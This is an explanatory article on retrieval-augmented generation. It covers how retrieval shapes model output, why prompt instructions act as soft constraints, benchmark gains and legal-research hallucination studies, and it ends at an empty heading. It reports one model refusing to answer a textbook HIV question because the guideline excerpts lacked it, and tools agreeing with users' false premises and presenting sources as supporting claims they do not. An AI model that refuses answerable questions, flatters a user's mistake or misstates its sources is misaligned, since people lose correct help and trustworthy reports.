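# What retrieval-augmented generation fixes in language model output, and which structural and legal constraints it leaves unenforced

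## How retrieval-augmented generation works, and what a constraint is

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model outside text to work from when it answers. A program searches a document collection and adds the results to the model's prompt before the model writes its answer. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coined the name for a system that answered questions using passages from Wikipedia. The method has since become the usual way to connect a model to documents outside its training data, such as a company's internal policies or yesterday's news. The main alternative is further training. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this as often impractical because it requires access to the model's weights and can damage its existing abilities.

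Organisations that deploy these systems usually want more than correct facts. A bank's assistant has to produce refund requests that the payment software can read, include certain notices, follow the fee policy and stay within the law. These requirements apply whatever the retrieved documents contain. How much retrieval helps meet them depends on how text in the prompt affects the model's output.

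### From documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits every document into passages, often called chunks, because whole documents are awkward to rank and to fit in a prompt. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into non-overlapping blocks of 100 words, which gave 21 million passages. Splitting at a fixed length takes little computation, but a cut can fall in the middle of a thought. Some systems therefore split where the subject changes, which usually requires an extra pass over the collection.

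Next an encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers, or vector, such that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. When a query arrives, the retriever embeds it too and looks for the passages whose vectors match it best. In the 2020 system the measure of a match is the inner product of the two vectors, which the retriever converts into a probability:

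p(z|x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

Here x is the query, z is a passage, and q(x) and d(z) are their vectors. An approximate search finds the highest-scoring passages without comparing the query with all 21 million.

An older method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It misses paraphrases but is good at matching rare strings such as names and product codes. When Lewis and colleagues replaced the embeddings in their system with BM25, accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. On FEVER, a fact-checking test whose claims centre on named entities, BM25 did slightly better than the embeddings. Many current systems run both methods and merge the rankings.

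The retriever then keeps only the k highest-ranked passages. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 or 10. Lower-ranked passages have no effect on the answer, even if they contain important information. In 90% of cases on FEVER, the ten highest-ranked articles included one that annotators had marked as evidence, so the model had no such article to use in the other 10%. A second, slower model may reorder the candidates before the top k are selected, which is called reranking.

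Finally, the program joins the query and the remaining passages into one prompt, typically with an instruction to answer from those passages. Tang and colleagues call this the default arrangement because it needs no change to the model. The model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one.

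### What retrieved text does to the output

Lewis and colleagues wrote the whole process as a single formula. For a query x and a possible output y,

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) · p(y|x, z), summed over the top k passages z.

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage. The second is the probability that the model writes y when it has the query and that passage in front of it, which is itself a product of one probability per token. (A variant of the system takes the sum afresh at every token, so that different passages can influence different words.)

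Suppose a shopper asks how long a shop accepts returns, and the retriever finds two passages, the current terms with weight 0.8 and an outdated leaflet with weight 0.2. The model answers "30 days" with probability 0.9 when given the current terms and 0.3 when given the leaflet. The overall probability of that answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the shop deletes the leaflet, the current terms carry all the weight and the probability rises to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is spread over other answers, most of them wrong.

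Changing the documents can greatly change a model's answers without any retraining. Lewis and colleagues built one index from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a 2018 copy, then asked the same model about 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands in between. The model named about 70% correctly when the index matched the year in question. It named 12% of the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index, and 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index.

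Retrieved text changes the probabilities of outputs but rules none of them out, because every term in the sum stays greater than zero when a passage is added. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that language models commonly give every possible string some positive probability, and that such models must therefore produce falsehoods some of the time. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, trace this property to training. The penalty for a word that does occur grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so training leaves a little probability on almost every word. Current systems usually put all k passages in one prompt, which replaces the sum with a single term, p(y|x, z₁, …, zₖ), and that term is positive for the same reason.

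Software often discards some tokens before picking one, but the common methods choose which to discard by likelihood rather than validity. In an example from Hewitt and colleagues, a document opens with "Donald", and an older model, GPT-2 large, gives the next word "Trump" a probability of 0.96. A standard cut-off at 95% then removes every other surname. The same procedure keeps an invalid token whenever the model gives it a high probability. A good retrieved passage may well push a bad output below the cut-off, but nobody has specified which outputs must be removed.

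This openness helps when retrieval misses the answer. In the 2020 experiments, the model correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions examples for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy spans from its passages would have scored zero on those examples.

By 2026 models often run the searches themselves. Anthropic documents a version for its Claude models in which the model determines when to search, receives the results as text, and can repeat the cycle many times within one request. Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, studied 14.44 million searches that AI agents sent to one research search service between June and December 2025. Sessions of two to ten queries averaged about four, and 54% of the new words in later queries had already appeared in text the agent had retrieved. Letting the model control the search means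 it can recover from a poor first query, but it also makes searching one of the model's uncertain outputs, so the model may not search at all. The results still enter the prompt as text, so the argument about probabilities applies to each round.

### Grounding, constraints and enforcement

A statement is grounded if the supplied sources support it. Hallucination has a less fixed meaning. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods, and mention a common alternative definition, output that is not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a conflict with the real world a factuality hallucination and a departure from the prompt or the supplied text a faithfulness hallucination.

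An answer copied from an outdated leaflet is grounded but false. An answer can also be true but ungrounded. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) put 18 questions three times each to commercial RAG products whose document collections did not contain the answers. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct, evidently because the model drew on its training. The product that answered least often, in 16.7% of trials, belonged to the authors' own employer, and 18 questions is a small sample, but the existence of true, ungrounded answers does not depend on the ranking. Some models are better at staying grounded, and others at recalling facts. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored OpenAI's o3 at 36.2% for staying within a supplied document and 57.1% for recalling facts from memory, while Gemini 2.5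 Flash scored 69.9% and 30.7%.

An answer can be true and grounded and still be unusable, because it lacks a mandatory warning or because the software downstream cannot read it. A constraint is a condition that an output or action must meet whatever the sources contain. Enforcement is a mechanism that makes a violation impossible or blocks it before it takes effect, whereas better prompts and better passages only make violations less likely.

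Research on automated planning makes a related distinction between hard constraints, whose violation makes a plan invalid, and soft ones, whose violation only makes it worse. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an instruction in a prompt behaves like a soft constraint even when its author means it as a hard one, because it influences the model but doesn't guarantee compliance. The paper's planning system checks hard rules with a model checker, a program that exhaustively tests a formal description of the plan against logical conditions, and uses a language model to judge preferences.

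The difference between a small chance of breaking a rule and no chance matters most when a system handles many cases. If a system breaks a rule in 0.1% of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through 1,000 of them without a violation is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. That is acceptable for many purposes, and human clerks make mistakes too. To enforce a rule, somebody has to write the condition in a form that a machine can test, and the machine will also enforce any mistakes in that version. This work is often worthwhile for a limit on who may receive money, but rarely for a preference about tone.

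*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for AI agents, separates constraints on formatting, meaning and tool use. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) distinguishes, among others, constraints on what a system may do, what information it may pass on, how it must reach an answer and the surface form of its response. Both classify constraints by the part of the system's behaviour they govern. Classifying them by what a checker would need to know is more useful for choosing a means of enforcement, and gives four kinds.

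- **Form.** The output must fit a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values it may have. A checker needs only the output and the schema.
- **Required content.** Certain items must appear, such as a warning or a mandatory clause. A checker needs the output and a list of what belongs in it. Standard retrieval makes no use of such a list: as Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan (2026), in *CA-RAG*, note, it selects passages mainly for their similarity to the query.
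- **Rules applied to a case.** The decision must follow from a rule together with the facts of the particular case, so a checker needs those facts as well.
- **Legal limits.** The output, and the conduct of the organisation behind it, must comply with the law. A checker may need information that lies outside the conversation altogether, such as how the organisation treated other people.

### A late-fee refund

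The following invented case contains all four. A customer with a premium account asks her bank's assistant to refund a $35 late fee. The bank waived one late fee for her eight months ago. Its policy allows one waiver in any 12 months, or two for premium accounts. To grant the request, the assistant must send a refund call (a structured message that the payment software executes) and write a reply that includes a notice the bank requires with every fee decision.

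The earlier waiver falls within the last 12 months, so the count is one. The account is premium, so the limit is two and the refund is due. A customer with a standard account and the same history would have reached the limit, and the assistant would have to refuse.

Suppose the retriever finds the bank's policy page on late fees and puts it in the prompt.

| Constraint | What the page can contribute | What can still go wrong |
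|---|---|---|
| Form: a valid refund call | A sample call, if the page includes one | The model writes "$35" where the software expects 35.00, or makes up a reason code |
| Required content: the notice | The exact wording, if it is on the same page | The model omits or rewords the notice, or the notice is on a page that ranked too low |
| Rule: waivers in the last 12 months | Both limits, one and two | The model miscounts, applies the standard limit, or lacks the customer's history |
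| Law | A summary of the bank's duties, if someone has written one | The summary is wrong or incomplete, or the duty concerns something other than the reply |

The page mainly helps by supplying the rule. Without it, the model could only guess at the bank's limits, perhaps from other banks' policies in its training data. The page contains nothing about this customer, so the assistant needs a separate lookup in the bank's records to get her account type and earlier waiver. Even with all the facts in the prompt, the model still has to count and compare. Kalai and colleagues caution that search may not help with miscalculation, citing an equally simple task in which models miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK".

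Splitting documents into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. If one passage ends after "one waiver in any 12 months" and the next begins with the exception for premium accounts, the retriever may return only the first. The model would then refuse the refund and could cite the bank's own policy in support. The decision would be wrong even though the statement about the policy was grounded in the retrieved text.

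Form is the easiest of the four to enforce, because constrained decoding can give every token that would break the schema a probability of zero. A call that fits the schema can still refund $350 or be made for a customer who has used up her waivers. To stop that, the bank needs an external checker, a program outside the model that tests the proposed refund against the account records before any money moves. This program checks one refund at a time, so it can't establish whether the bank treats customers with similar histories alike, as anti-discrimination law may require. Checking that means comparing thousands of decisions, and a policy page in the prompt does not determine the result.

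## What retrieval fixes in factual answers

In the refund case, the policy page gave the model the bank's limits on waivers, which it could otherwise only have guessed. Retrieval helps in the same way whenever a model lacks a fact that some document contains. The fact may have been too rare in the training data for the model to learn, newer than that data, or never public. Retrieval also lets the reader check an answer against the retrieved text.

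### Facts too rare to learn

A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and it tends to recall a fact better the more often the training text repeated it. Kalai and colleagues give a rough lower bound on errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, a model fresh from its initial training should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. Later training can teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the fact is still missing. With retrieval, the model copies the birthday from a document placed in the prompt, so the birthday has to appear in only one document that the retriever can find.

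Questions that combine several facts are also hard because the model must recall every one. A model that recalls each of three facts with probability 0.8 will recall all three only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51, if the recalls are independent). Cheng and colleagues built the search part of their FACTS benchmark around obscure entities and multi-step questions because a model's weights are less likely to contain all the facts these require.

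The most direct way to measure the benefit is to ask one model the same questions with search off and then on. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports this comparison for four models, run in August 2026. The 783 questions concerned dated facts from before May 2024, so each model could in principle have known every answer. With search on, the model could choose to search up to twice per question. The last column of the table covers a separate set of 288 questions about facts newer than the models' training data.

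| Model | Older facts, search off | Older facts, search on | Share of errors removed | Newer facts, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 57% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 62% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 51% | 66.2% |

The two smaller models gained more than 30 percentage points on the older facts, and the two larger ones gained about 15. Most of that difference is because the larger models had fewer errors to fix. Search removed a similar share of errors in all four models, between half and about two thirds.

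Search also introduced some errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on 681 of the 783 questions. On 295 of them, its answer was wrong without search and right with it, and on 33 it was right without search and wrong with it. That is about nine corrections for each new error, which is a good ratio for most purposes. Another 210 answers were right both times, and 143 were wrong both times.

Recent models also did better with search in other tests. *Search Arena* (2025) ran Gemini models on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and scores rose significantly with search, levelling off at around 90%. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card reports that gpt-5-thinking's rate of false claims on FActScore, a test built on biographies, was 3.7% without web browsing and 1.0% with it.

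The rates are much higher on HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives a hallucination rate of about 60% for Claude Opus 4.5 without search and about 30% with it. Search removed roughly half of the errors on HalluHard and nearly three quarters on the biographies, but how many errors remain depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

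### Facts the model could not have learned

Kale created the 288 newer questions by rewriting older ones, such as who was chief executive of a company in 2021, to ask who holds the post now. Kale kept only those whose answers had changed after the training data of all four models ended. A model working from memory could at best name the previous holder, and without searching, the models answered none of the questions correctly. Search therefore accounts for all of the 61% to 71% in the table.

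A stronger model helps little with such questions. GPT-5 beat GPT-5-mini by 23 points on the older facts when neither could search, but by only 3 points on the newer facts when both could.

The quality of the search matters more. Kale also built a program that sent every question to Google, had the model summarise the top two results, and asked it to answer from the summary. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. The program probably did better partly because it always searched, whereas the models that could skip the search did so on 6% to 13% of questions.

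Retrieval can supply private facts as well as new ones. The refund assistant needs the bank's own records because neither training on public text nor a web search would reveal the customer's earlier waiver. The program that searches these records can also check who is asking and leave out anything that person has no right to see.

Public benchmarks measure this benefit poorly, because a private document published for a test can end up in the next model's training data. Kale's newer questions are a reasonable substitute, since the model has had no chance to learn those answers either. But they probably understate how hard it is to search a company's files, because the web usually describes a change of chief executive on many pages, while an internal rule may appear in only one file.

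### Statements a reader can trace

Without retrieval, a reader who doubts an answer has to research the question again. A model can name a source from memory, but it may have invented the source or cited a real one that does not support the claim. With retrieval, the program can log the passages it supplied, and the model can cite one of them.

In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of retrieval using a 156-page German clinical guideline for cancer of the mouth. They put 50 questions to five models, with and without retrieval. With retrieval, each model received the five best passages from the guideline, of about 400 tokens each. The share of answers with a citation grounded in the supplied text rose from zero to between 51% and 89%, depending on the model. Vollmer and colleagues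 point out that the zero follows from the design, because a model that receives no passages cannot cite them. The results with retrieval are more informative, because they show that some models still gave a substantial minority of answers without a citation that a clinician could follow.

A citation in a search-based answer may still have come from the model's memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) therefore classifies claims by whether their cited evidence came from search results or the model's own knowledge. A program can make that distinction using a log of retrieved passages.

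Vollmer and colleagues also used another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to score the content of the answers. It received the question, a reference answer and the response, but no information about which model wrote the response or whether that model had the guideline. A response counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or made up specifics. With the guideline, the hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4% of answers across the five models, and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5.

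That effect is larger than in the web-search tests, partly because the reference answers came from the same guideline that the retriever searched. The result is useful to a hospital that wants answers to follow this guideline, but it is weaker evidence that retrieval makes answers medically correct in general, especially since the guideline dates from 2021. The measured rates also depend on who marks the answers. In an earlier round, human experts found hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers from one unaided model, Mistral Small, and in 7.3% of those from a GPT-5 assistant equipped with the guideline. In the later, paired round, the experts' overall rate was close to the judge's. They could also tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, so their ratings were not blind.

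Retrieval cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, and shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong. This is a less serious objection, because the fall in hallucinations remained large after Vollmer and colleagues adjusted for length.

### When the gain is small

Retrieval adds little when the model can already answer correctly without it. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) tested search-based products on the capitals of 249 countries and territories. One OpenAI model that could search never did so and answered every question correctly. Google's AI Overviews made the only mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of the country of Georgia.

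Medical questions often fall between these extremes, because textbooks and public websites cover much of the material. Vollmer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which found an average odds ratio of 1.35 for RAG in biomedicine (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). This means that retrieval multiplied the odds of a correct answer, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, by 1.35. For a model that starts at 60% accuracy, the odds would rise from 1.5 to about 2.03, or 67% accuracy. A model that starts at 90% would reach about 92%.

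In the first case retrieval removes about a sixth of the errors, much less than in Kale's test. The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average, and individual systems can fall well outside it. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5's score from 52% to 66% on 488 medical questions, but warns that the researchers knew the questions and could choose documents to match. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, retrieval from clinical guidelines slightly lowered the scores of two models. In one answer, the model declined to name the main cell types that HIV infects, saying the guideline excerpts did not cover this. This is textbook biology, so the instruction to rely on the documents may have prevented an answer the model could have given from memory.

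The HIV researchers then removed the questions for which a model's answer was that the guidelines lacked the information. On the rest, retrieval improved the smaller model's answers to complex questions but still worsened its answers to simple ones. Any organisation that adds retrieval should probably test it separately on the easy questions its users ask most often.

*Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) shows most clearly how the gain varies with the strength of the model. Twenty-five models answered 104 radiology questions under three conditions. Average accuracy was 67% unaided, 69% with a single round of retrieval, and 75% with a system that searched a radiology reference site for evidence on each possible diagnosis and compiled a report.

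A small model, Ministral-8B, scored 47% unaided and 66% with the report. OpenAI's o3 rose from 86% to 88%, and the large DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82% to 80%. With a single round of retrieval, o3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 all scored slightly lower than unaided, although differences of one to three questions could easily be chance. The figures for small models probably overstate what the documents alone contributed, because larger models prepared the search terms and wrote the report.

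Vollmer and colleagues found the same pattern in accuracy, which their judge scored from 1 to 5. Retrieval added between 0.72 and 0.94 points for the three weaker models. The two strongest gained 0.36 and 0.30, neither statistically significant. Both had started near the top of the scale, which left less room to improve, but their hallucination rates still fell sharply.

Models also continue to improve without any change in retrieval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. Such improvements leave fewer errors for retrieval to correct about facts a model can learn in training, but they don't give the model private records or news from after its training.

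The gap between models narrows when they can all search. Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) tested four models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Search added 34 to 76 points, and the gap between the best and worst model shrank from 48 points to under 6. The page promotes a search product, so its questions may favor search, but Kale's results show the same narrowing. GPT-5-mini with search scored 84.6% on the older facts, well above GPT-5 without it. For simple factual questions, a cheap model with search can be a better purchase than an expensive one without.

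Giving a model the right document improves its factual answers more than having it reason more. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) scored models' verdicts on political claims from 0 to 1, averaging performance over the possible verdicts. Where reasoning helped, it added 0.06 on average. Curated summaries of relevant fact-checks added 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, even though both could already search the web. Gemini models did worse with web search than without it. For a specialised task, a general search engine may be no substitute for selecting good documents in advance.

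### Long prompts and retraining

An organisation with a small collection could skip the retriever and put every document into every prompt, which would remove the risk of the retriever missing a relevant passage. Vollmer and colleagues' retriever found the reference passage among its top five results 92% of the time, whereas a prompt with the full guideline would always contain it. The model would still have to find the relevant lines among 156 pages.

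The main drawback is cost. Five passages of 400 tokens total 2,000 tokens, while the full guideline is about 94,000 at a rough 600 tokens a page, so the model has to process nearly 50 times as much text for each question. Providers may charge less for text that repeats from one request to the next, so the cost for a single manual may be lower than the token count suggests. A very large collection won't fit in a prompt at all. The Wikipedia copy that Lewis and colleagues indexed in 2020 held about 2.1 billion words, while the longest prompt that any of Wind and colleagues' 25 models accepts is 10 million tokens.

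Long prompts are as easy to keep current as a retrieval index, since someone only has to replace the file. They make answers slightly harder to trace, because the log shows that the model had the whole collection, not which five passages it used. Retrieval is cheap to run by comparison. The web searches in Kale's test cost about one cent per question, not counting the cost of the extra text the model had to read.

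Retraining on the documents avoids the longer prompts, but the new information has to compete with everything else in the model's weights. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* describes a model fine-tuned (trained further on specialist data) to diagnose rare diseases. It ranked the correct disease first in 47.6% of cases when that disease was in its training set, and in 7.0% when it was not. A system with retrieval reached 13.8% on the diseases missing from that training set, which is still poor but nearly twice as good.

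In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses. Retrieval clearly beat answering from memory, while fine-tuning on medical data helped only marginally. The two methods can also work together. In Wind and colleagues' test, the medically trained MedGemma-27B scored 71% unaided and 81% with the multi-step system.

Retraining is also the hardest of the three to keep current and to trace. If the bank changes its waiver limit, updating a retrieval system means editing one page, but a retrained model needs another round of training and may still produce the old limit because nothing deletes it from the weights. The weights also don't record which document a statement came from. Retraining makes more sense for patterns that should apply to every answer, such as a profession's terminology or a house style, because no single passage contains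 them.

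## Factual errors that remain after retrieval

Search removed between half and two thirds of the errors in Kale's test, but the four models still got between 9% and 25% of the older questions wrong. Law is a good field for studying the errors that remain, because legal answers cite sources that anyone can look up, and courts keep a public record when lawyers rely on bad sources.

Some of the strongest claims for retrieval also concern law. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a short article in the Georgetown Law Technology Review, Zhang (2025) calls retrieval the "most robust structural solution" to unreliable legal output. Zhang's main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers filed a brief citing six nonexistent decisions and told the court that they had asked ChatGPT to verify them. A system that looks up cases in a database should make that mistake far less often. LexisNexis, one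 of the two dominant legal research companies in the United States, went further and advertised "hallucination-free" citations, apparently meaning that each one linked to a real document.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 legal queries. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers registered the queries publicly before running them, so they could not later select only those that made the products look bad.

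They ran the queries between March and May 2024 on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and, for comparison, GPT-4 without retrieval. They labeled every answer by hand, and an independent reviewer who checked 48 of the answers agreed with 85.4% of the labels.

The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly presented a source as supporting a statement. It counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. An answer could faithfully repeat the retrieved text and still count as a hallucination, for example if it repeated an overruled decision, which is no longer law.

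| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 19% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | just over 1 in 6 |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinations* | | | |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

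The causes add up to more than 100% for some products because one hallucination can have several causes. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the queries, according to the summary in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. Westlaw's product is the closest comparison because it appears to run on GPT-4. It hallucinated on 33%, so retrieval and the vendor's other engineering together removed about a quarter of the hallucinations. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, the longest of the three products, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake.

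Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, which is why it left so many queries unanswered. It fully answered 38% of queries, and nearly half of those answers contained a hallucination. A tool's hallucination rate across all queries can therefore be low even when the rate is high among the answers people actually use.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard queries, so these rates are not estimates for everyday legal work. Thomson Reuters responded that its internal tests showed a lower rate. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes a critic who points out that the vendors have not made their data public, and notes that both companies have since released newer products.

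### Newer tests

The most favourable newer result comes from a July 2025 test by Vals AI, an evaluation company. LLRX reports that three legal tools scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and human lawyers 69%. Tools with an error rate of about one in five can therefore still outscore the lawyers in the comparison. The test did not include Lexis or Westlaw, so it does not show how much those two have improved.

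A randomised trial with 127 law students, which LLRX also describes, supports part of Zhang's argument. Students who used a tool with retrieval produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

Results were much worse on a task that requires an exhaustive search. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly, Lexis+ AI 64%, and a standard RAG system 66%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%.

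STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. It attaches definitions and cross-references to each provision, and a language model then judges every provision that passes a keyword filter. This takes about 3.3 hours for one question across 50 states.

The answer key from lawyers at the US Department of Labor was incomplete. Of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, 135 were real laws that the lawyers had missed, and correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, which exaggerates STARA's lead. The effect is probably small for Westlaw, because only 5 of the 47 apparent false positives they checked were right. If that rate held for all 596 of Westlaw's apparent false positives, its accuracy would rise by about four points.

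### The right passage is missing

Answers can have high error rates even when each stage of the system is fairly reliable. Suppose a retriever finds the right passage for 90% of questions, 95% of those passages are still current, and the model reads 95% of them correctly. Only about 81% of questions pass all three stages (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95).

Retrieval often fails in law because finding the right material requires knowing what the legal issue is. One of the Stanford queries asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved passages about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, which resembled the question's wording but didn't help answer it.

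Relevant laws are harder to find from the public's questions because people describe their problems in everyday words. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025) used 1,039 questions citizens sent to the South Korean government to search for the laws officials cited in their replies. For 52% to 56% of the questions, depending on the search method, none of those laws appeared among the top 200 passages. A better model can do little about this unless it also improves the search.

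Kim and Lee also tried to separate retrieval faults from generation faults. They had GPT-4o compare each answer with the official reply and name the reason for any error. For answers written by GPT-4o, it named misinterpretation about 72% of the time and retrieval about 27%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the search results, which missed every cited law for more than half of the questions. The judge's prompt contained the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages, so GPT-4o had no record of what the search had found. An evaluator needs a log of those passages to separate the two kinds of fault reliably.

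Answers were also generally better when relevant laws ranked near the top of the 20 passages the model received. Kim and Lee argue that finding more of the relevant laws among the first 200 passages can make answers worse, but this effect was statistically significant in only 3 of their 12 configurations.

Sometimes the passage is not in the collection. STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had set through regulations or official policy. Its keyword filter also removed some statutes with unusual wording. A missing passage can make an answer incomplete as well as wrong, for example when the passage contains a required warning.

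### Outdated and conflicting sources

A retriever usually compares a passage's meaning with the question's, and the result doesn't change when a court overrules the decision in the passage. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as valid law while citing the decision that had overruled that case.

Checking whether each cited case is still good law would catch some of these errors. It would have missed another Lexis+ AI answer, which applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws after the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The cited case was still good law, but it described the old test. Westlaw's product may have made reliance on overruled cases harder to spot. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as overruled. A statement from an overruled case would then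 stay in the answer without a citation, and the reader would lose the best clue that it was wrong.

Retrieved statutes can also contain expired rules. Michigan's legal code still includes a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. STARA found this formula and answered that Michigan uses it. The error was partly due to the question, which did not specify whether expired rules counted.

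*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that citing a real source is not enough, because the source must also support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and court on the relevant date. A program can filter passages by jurisdiction, court and date if someone has recorded them, but the text of a passage often does not include them.

When the retriever returns conflicting sources, the model must determine which one prevails. In law, that depends on which court decided each case and when. One Westlaw answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as reversing the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do. Another answer presented a three-judge panel's view as the position of a federal appeals court, although the full court had since overruled it.

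A legal database can't delete overruled decisions the way a shop can delete an outdated leaflet, because lawyers need them to understand how the law developed and sometimes to deal with events that took place under the old rule. The system therefore needs to label these decisions clearly as overruled and take that status into account when ranking them.

### Misread passages

Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of the hallucinations in Westlaw's product, often when the retrieved sources seemed relevant. Legal opinions are easy to misread because they describe positions that the court goes on to reject. In one case, the defendant had announced that it would recognise users' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, and Westlaw's answer attributed this position to the court. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping as if it were in force, citing the decision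 in which the state's supreme court struck it down.

Misreading is also common when two provisions use similar words. Afane and colleagues asked which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool produced 20 wrong positive answers, some based on statutes about deductions for child support.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) shows how much hallucination depends on the model when the retriever stays the same. The study combined two retrievers with four models and asked 317 questions about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a French-language civil code. It counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted or did not support it. Depending on the system, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one such claim, and most of those contained only one.

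With an embedding-based retriever called E5, 20% of GPT-4's answers about the GDPR contained a hallucinated claim, compared with 36% for GPT-5 and 48% for a small Llama model. GPT-5's rate was higher than GPT-4's partly because it made more claims per answer. But the evidence contradicted a claim in 5% of GPT-5's answers, compared with 11% of GPT-4's.

These figures are rough. On the civil code, the best system had a contradicted claim in 16.6% of its answers but a hallucinated claim of any kind in 8.3%. Under the paper's definitions, the first figure cannot exceed the second, so 8.3% is probably too low.

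A false premise in a user's question can also cause a model to make errors. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not require. On a separate set of GDPR questions written by a legal expert, all six systems that Das and colleagues tested hallucinated more often on false-premise questions than on general research questions. In the Stanford study, however, accuracy was highest on false-premise questions, and Lexis+ AI often corrected the user. Both studies included few of these questions, so it is unclear how common the problem is in current products.

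### Passages that do not contain the answer

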